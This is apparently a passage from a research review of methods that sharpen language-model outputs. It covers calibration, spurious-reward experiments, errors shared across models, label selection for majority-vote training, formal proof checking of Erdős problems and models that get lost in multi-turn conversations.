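Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUC 0.48). The model's stated confidence was a better predictor (AUC 0.74). Kumaran and colleagues argue that when a model chooses the most likely token at each step, those probabilities alone give no evidence of a mistake. A separate evaluation of the finished answer could provide that evidence.

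The researchers found signs of such an evaluation in the activations at the line break just after the answer. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted which wrong answers the model would reject with an AUC of 0.96, even though the model had not yet reached the instruction to check its answer at that point. When they corrupted the answer in the input, the model lost almost all of its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability.

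The activations also held some information about which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, its stated confidence and other outward signals predicted which changes would succeed no better than chance. The activation classifier did only modestly better, with an AUC of 0.61. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the outward signals.

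A developer would need the correct answers to train a classifier that predicts successful corrections. The classifier that predicts rejection needs only the model's own verdicts, but it reproduces the mistakes in them, and the model wrongly accepts most incorrect answers.

### Calibration after further training

A model's confidence may become unreliable from one version to the next. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training them to follow instructions and satisfy human raters makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Tuned models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

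*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this overconfidence as a basic cause of poor calibration in tuned models. It is a particular concern for methods that use a model's judgment of its own responses as a reward or to derive steering vectors.

Further training doesn't have to damage calibration. *CALIBER* (2026), for example, rewards a model for correct answers and for accurate confidence estimates made before and after it reasons. Developers still need to measure calibration on the version of the model they plan to sharpen.

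### Random and wrong rewards

Even a large gain may have little to do with the information an intervention is supposed to use. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
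| A wrong majority answer, on problems chosen for this | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

On this model and test, majority votes produced a gain of 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than coin tosses did. Without that random control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the votes.

Random and wrong rewards seldom helped models from the Llama and OLMo families and sometimes lowered their accuracy. They also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Rewards that did not use correct answers changed its accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

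Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a habit the model already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code. The responses with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more.

The breakdown by problem supports this explanation. After 150 steps with random rewards, the model got 78 more problems right. Of these, 64 came from the 142 problems on which it had switched from ordinary language to code. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, it got nine fewer right. Starting each response with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without training.

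### The dispute over the cause

Random rewards should raise a response's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, a safety limit in the training method, upsets this balance. Clipping stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach that limit at 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Tokens that are already likely can therefore become more likely on average. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains.

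Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly recalled problems it had seen before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models scored zero on a newer benchmark.

They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged its performance. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, but it shows that the large gains from random rewards did not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

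Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen base models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat format. Part of the apparent gain from training only recovered accuracy the models already had without that format. Chandak and colleagues likewise dispute the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as full explanations. They calculate that clipping provides too weak a signal to improve accuracy directly, although it makes the model's outputs less varied. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. QwQ comes from the Qwen team, so the Llama result is stronger evidence against a cause specific to Qwen.

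Later work adds evidence for more than one cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how training with spurious rewards activates memorized answers in Qwen models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Cues in the prompt can therefore affect training even when neither the problem nor the reward contains useful information.

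These explanations can each be partly true, since clipping could strengthen both memorized answers and useful habits. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. They also found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so it is easy to mistake a result specific to Qwen for a general one.

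The random control is useful whatever the cause, because it measures how much of the gain appears without information about the answer. The constants and noise used to test contrastive decoding served the same purpose.

### Errors shared between samples and models

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote will be right only 80% of the time.

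Different models share many errors, as samples from a single model do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

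This can make voting worse than using one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

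High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

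shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The same pattern appeared in 15 open models when simple classifiers judged claims from the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard if it is less accurate.

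Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. But if both accept only the second claim, there is no contradiction and this check misses the error. An entrenched misreading is likely to produce consistent errors like this.

Shared errors also distort measurements that use another model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

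For techniques that subtract a reference, by contrast, a low correlation is a disadvantage, because the reference has to share the main model's error.

### Evidence for the seven techniques

The table shows which measurements the studies in the preceding sections made. "Missing" applies only to those studies.

| Technique | Individual changes | Confidence and correctness beforehand | Control without the information | Shared errors |
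|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in image models | A few examples, no counts | Missing | References with a different kind of damage | Alignment of the two predictions' errors, in a toy problem |
| Guidance in text generation | Success rate of each prompt (the four prompt fates), but not confidence in errors | Missing | Missing for the choice of positions to hide or reopen | Repetition with and without the prompt |
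| Contrastive decoding | Shift on each question, and right answers made wrong | Ranking by the contrast, not by the model's confidence | Constants, noise and sham methods | Strength of the same hallucination in both predictions |
| Self-training | Corrections and new errors in one study, confidence in errors in another | Accuracy of the most confident labels | Random labels | Coherent errors compared with scattered ones |
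| Entropy minimization | Number of changed answers, usually without verdicts | Ranking of tumour scores, but not calibration | New batch statistics without sharpening | Bias toward particular classes |
| Reinforcement learning from agreement or confidence | Verdicts and preferences in the 25-problem experiment, verdicts in larger runs | Agreement and correctness on some training sets | Random, wrong and format-only rewards | Whether errors cancel across a batch |
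| Activation steering | Corrections and new errors, but not confidence in unfixed errors | Attention patterns and correctness | Random and reversed directions | Missing |

The largest gap is in the first column. Several studies counted corrections and new errors, but few also tracked confidence in the errors that remained. The 25-problem experiment comes closest, but it is too small to estimate how common entrenchment is. For image guidance, even the counts of corrections and new errors are missing.

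Gupta and Joshi recommend several of these measurements for reinforcement learning. They ask researchers to report results for individual problems, include random and format-only rewards, test more than one model family and use benchmarks newer than the models. They also advise researchers to track true accuracy alongside the reward throughout training, and not to treat entropy as a sign that training is going well.

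## Safeguards that bring in outside evidence or delay commitment

Confidence thresholds, entropy filters and automatic resets all measure reliability using the signal that the method is strengthening, so they cannot detect confident errors in that signal.

A developer who can get true labels for only some training problems can test this principle. The best problems to label are those on which the model's mistakes do the most damage. If the model's confidence could identify these problems, using it to choose which ones to label would work better than choosing at random.

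### Choosing which labels to buy

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing labels during reinforcement learning from majority votes. They trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on DAPO-17k. Most methods used true answers for 20% of the problems and majority votes for the rest. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

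| Source of the labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers, where the model's answers had the highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true answers, where its responses had the lowest probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20% true answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
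| True answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing by entropy or probability worked about as well as choosing at random. None of the three methods was consistently better than using no true labels, so adding about 3,500 of them per pass through the data gave almost no benefit.

Another experiment in the study suggests why. Training on all the majority votes collapsed, as it had in earlier studies, but it stayed stable when the researchers gave wrong votes a weight of zero. Wilson and colleagues had found that errors from wrong votes largely cancel within a batch, but they trained for only 20 steps, and the errors evidently add up over a longer run.

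Masking every wrong vote requires all the true answers, so it explains the collapse but is not a practical remedy. The researchers' own method, CARE, aims to obtain the true answers that would change training the most. In this kind of training, each response has an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. The value of obtaining a true answer is the distance between the advantages computed from it and those computed from the vote.

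When five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer, the distance is 5.3 if two of the other three are right. It is only 2.8 if none are right, because scoring against the true answer then gives every response a reward of 0, so the problem doesn't affect the update. A label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes finds the right answer but gives the same wrong answer more often.

CARE has to estimate this value before it knows the true answer. It uses two small classifiers:

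1. The first estimates whether each majority vote is right. In the mathematics tests, the method kept the 10 to 25% of votes that looked most reliable.
2. The second estimates the value of a label for each remaining problem. The developer buys labels for the problems with the highest estimates, and the method leaves the others out of training.

CARE closed 55 to 88% of the gap between majority votes and full labelling. Per label, it gained roughly three to four times as much accuracy as full labelling did. Leaving out doubtful votes explains part of the gain, since the other selection methods also did better when they trained on the true answers alone. On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the labels and exceeded it with 80%.

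Training took about 8% longer than with random selection. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics and logic puzzles. The study's goal is the best checkpoint in each run, and a user would need labelled test problems to find it.

CARE's classifiers use the model's activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses. Internal signals can therefore help find errors, but the classifiers learn which signals accompany wrong votes by training on true answers. The principle applies to signals that nobody has checked against outside evidence on similar inputs.

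### What external checks can certify

Some tasks have an automatic check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program on tests | The program gives the expected output on those inputs | Errors on other inputs, and tests based on the same misreading as the program |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A difference between the formal statement and the intended one |
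| Retrieved documents | The answer agrees with the documents | Errors in the documents, and a search for the wrong thing |

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap in a draft proof by ChatGPT. Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, found and repaired the gap while writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers noticed the gap only after the formal proof was finished.

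This guarantee covers only the statement as someone wrote it in Lean. For example, "1/2 × 2" equals 1 if the numbers are fractions, but 0 if they are Lean's natural numbers, where division rounds down. Lean would accept a correct proof of either result. The example comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean.

Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. In 48% of these cases, the formal version misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from how Lean represents numbers and operations. *Sage* (2026) notes that compilers can't detect such mismatches. In an example from *KELPS* (2025), a model wrote *a* where the problem had *a*², and the result was still valid code.

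A well-documented case is Erdős Problem 728, a question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on January 4, 2026 that Aristotle had proved it. The published problem was vague, so it was unclear whether the proof addressed the version Erdős had intended. Aristotle produced a formal proof of the intended version two days later. Lean could confirm that each proof was valid, but people had to work out which question Erdős had meant.

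Aristotle's earlier proof of Erdős Problem 124 raised the same concern. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on a Lean forum whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm the formal statement. The statement did contain an unintended extra condition, but the proof didn't use it.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind study in which only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and argues that formal proofs solve this problem. Formal proofs rule out faulty arguments, but a proof can be valid and still address the wrong question.

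Several safeguards apply to the statement itself:

- **Writing it in advance.** In 2026, formal proofs of statements already in the Formal Conjectures collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem. Nobody could have adjusted those statements to fit the proofs.
- **Testing its definitions.** The collection includes 2,144 simple test statements. If an easy case that should be true turns out to be false, a definition is probably wrong.
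- **Attacking it with provers.** The maintainers regularly run AI provers on the collection, and the proofs and disproofs they find mostly expose faulty statements.
- **Comparing it with the original.** *AIProver* (2026) has a model match each clause of the original theorem to the formal statement, then look for anything extra. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a separate check of whether the submission proves the problem as posed. A model that misread the theorem may repeat its mistake in either check.

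These safeguards take time. In *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), building the theorems that test whether a formal statement has the right meaning took about ten minutes per problem, even with a language model drafting them. People also had to verify a reference version first.

Retrieved documents are a weaker check, because the system's reading of the question affects what it searches for. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved answers, but every retrieval method still did worse when a question arrived in pieces than all at once. Splitting the question also changed which documents the system found.

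### Keeping several readings open

A majority vote can't correct a misreading that most samples share, but rewording the prompt may change how the model reads it. Suppose a model reads the original prompt correctly in 30% of samples and two rewordings correctly in 60% and 75%. A vote over many samples of the original prompt will almost certainly pick the wrong reading. Pooling equal numbers of samples from all three wordings raises the right reading's share to 55%, enough to win a large vote.

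The rewordings must not repeat the mistake. A model that has already taken "queen" to mean a monarch might rephrase the chess prompt as "a royal woman beside a knight", and more samples of that wording would entrench the error.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions into short, reworded points and gave models the whole list at once. The models kept 95% of their original performance on average, though three of the smaller ones kept 86 to 92%. Rewording therefore had only a modest effect on these tasks, but the original instructions were clear, and ambiguous prompts may be more sensitive to it.

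A model can also answer each plausible reading separately and label the answers. The two proofs for Problem 728 are an example, and the Formal Conjectures collection encourages contributors to write several formal versions of an ambiguous claim. This takes more work as the number of readings grows, and it fails if the right reading isn't among them.

Combining different models can add interpretations that one model would miss, but the errors they share limit what a vote can correct. When the models disagree, asking the user may be more useful than choosing an answer by vote.

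### Models that get lost in conversation

Users often reveal what they want over several messages, and a model may settle on an interpretation before it has all the information. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, split each into pieces, and had another language model play the user and reveal at most one piece per turn.

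The models' average performance was 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. They often guessed at missing details, proposed a solution early and then relied on it too heavily. Even their correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction.

On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they answered later, but the researchers did not control when models answered, so easier conversations could explain part of the difference.

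Lowering the temperature, a simple form of sharpening, did little to help in conversations. A temperature of 0 reduced the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model had the full instruction from the start, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations. Repeating the user's information helped more. GPT-4o scored 59.1 in ordinary conversations, 65.3 when each message repeated all the earlier ones, and 76.6 when a final message restated everything, compared with 93.0 with the full instruction from the start.

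### Newer models and possible causes

Newer models have the same problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from more than 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 94.7% to 60.8%.

Success depends on both inferring what the user wants and carrying it out. If a model infers the right request half the time and then completes 95% of those tasks, it succeeds about 48% of the time. Perfect execution would raise this only to 50%, so sharpening execution can't compensate for misread requests.

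Their remedy is to have a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, following rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the matching full instructions. Rewriting raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a system that retrieved facts from earlier messages reached only 56.5%, so forgetting seems to be a small part of the problem. In Laban and Hayashi's test, restating the user's messages had already raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 16 points, so much of the improvement may come from having the user's messages in one place.

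Liu and colleagues argue that larger or better-trained models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks information about the user's intent. That argument fits real users who leave things out, but in this benchmark the model has all the information by the last turn. Scores also varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 scoring 39.4% and DeepSeek 78.4% on programming in conversations.

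Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 and also found that the drop depends on the model and the task. To see how much the models' own earlier replies contributed, they replaced every one with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effect was larger in some conversations. The researchers selected 237 that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, so some improvements may have come just from regenerating the later replies. In a control on one model, editing a reply helped more than regeneration alone.

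Those conversations were simulated, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar pattern with real patients' questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may be due to harder follow-up questions rather than the conversation itself.

### When to ask for clarification

A clarifying question is worth asking when the expected harm from misreading a request outweighs the interruption to the user. If a model estimates a 30% chance that it has misread a request, and a mistake would waste an hour, a one-minute question is clearly worthwhile. Liu and colleagues caution that users usually expect an immediate answer and may dislike repeated questions.

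A model that asks only when it is unsure will not ask about its confident misreadings. Stating its reading at the start, such as "I take 'queen' to mean the chess piece", would let the user correct those too. This suggestion is an inference from the principle at the start of the section, and it works only if the user reads the statement.

If an answer has already gone wrong, the user can help by pointing to the first mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is.

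### Agents that settle early

An agent uses tools over many steps, so an early misreading can determine what it searches for and which evidence it sees. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this inside the model. They ran a document-searching agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, and measured how similar the model's activations were across runs at the same step.

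When similarity at the fourth step was greater, the runs varied less in how many steps they took (a correlation of −0.35). The pattern also appeared in two other models and on another benchmark. But much of it arose because runs that had found similar documents also behaved similarly. The correlation disappeared after the researchers accounted for the full text of those documents, and it was close to zero on the harder questions.

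The measure did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance. A monitor using three partial runs could predict how much the runs would vary, with an AUC of 0.81. The monitor could help decide where to run more samples or gather more evidence, but questions with consistent runs would still need a separate check.

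The researchers also tested adding a prompt at the third step that told the agent to commit to a strategy. It reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with filler text of the same length. Compared with the agent with no added text, the reduction was 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt did not make the agent more accurate. Accuracy was 90.8% with the prompt, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither.

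In a preliminary steering test on five questions, researchers added a direction that pointed from more variable runs toward stable, accurate ones. Variation fell on two questions and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three, and steering sometimes disrupted the agent's reasoning. The test is too small to show whether the method works.

Both interventions encouraged commitment, so neither shows whether delaying it would help. A delay is most likely to help when new evidence arrives in the meantime, such as another message from the user or a document that contradicts the first reading. Weak early guidance in an image generator can preserve a less likely reading, but the prompt gives the model no new evidence as the picture forms.

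### An order of steps before sharpening

The table puts these safeguards and the earlier measurements in a practical order. No experiment has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State how the system reads the task, and have the user confirm it. | Inference from the Erdős problems and the conversation studies |
| 2. Gather all the requirements into one request. | Experiments with simulated users |
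| 3. Label a sample of real inputs and check how often the model's favoured answer is right. With 100 labels, the margin of error is at most about 10 points. If the favoured answers are mostly wrong, don't sharpen. | Experiments link this measure to success, but the cutoff is a judgment |
| 4. If the task has an exact check, use it instead of confidence to select or reward answers. | Experiments comparing true answers with votes and confidence |
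| 5. Test the method beside a control that lacks its supposed information. Count corrections and new errors, and track confidence in the remaining errors. | Experiments in which random rewards, noise or constants explained much of a gain |
| 6. If the method trains on the model's own labels, buy true labels where votes are likely to mislead, and leave out other doubtful votes. | Experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters |
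| 7. Start with a low strength, and increase it only after checking the reading. | Inference; the image experiments measured quality and variety, not correct readings |
| 8. Keep the original model, and stop when accuracy on separate labelled inputs falls, even if confidence is still rising. | Experiments with entropy minimization and majority-vote training |
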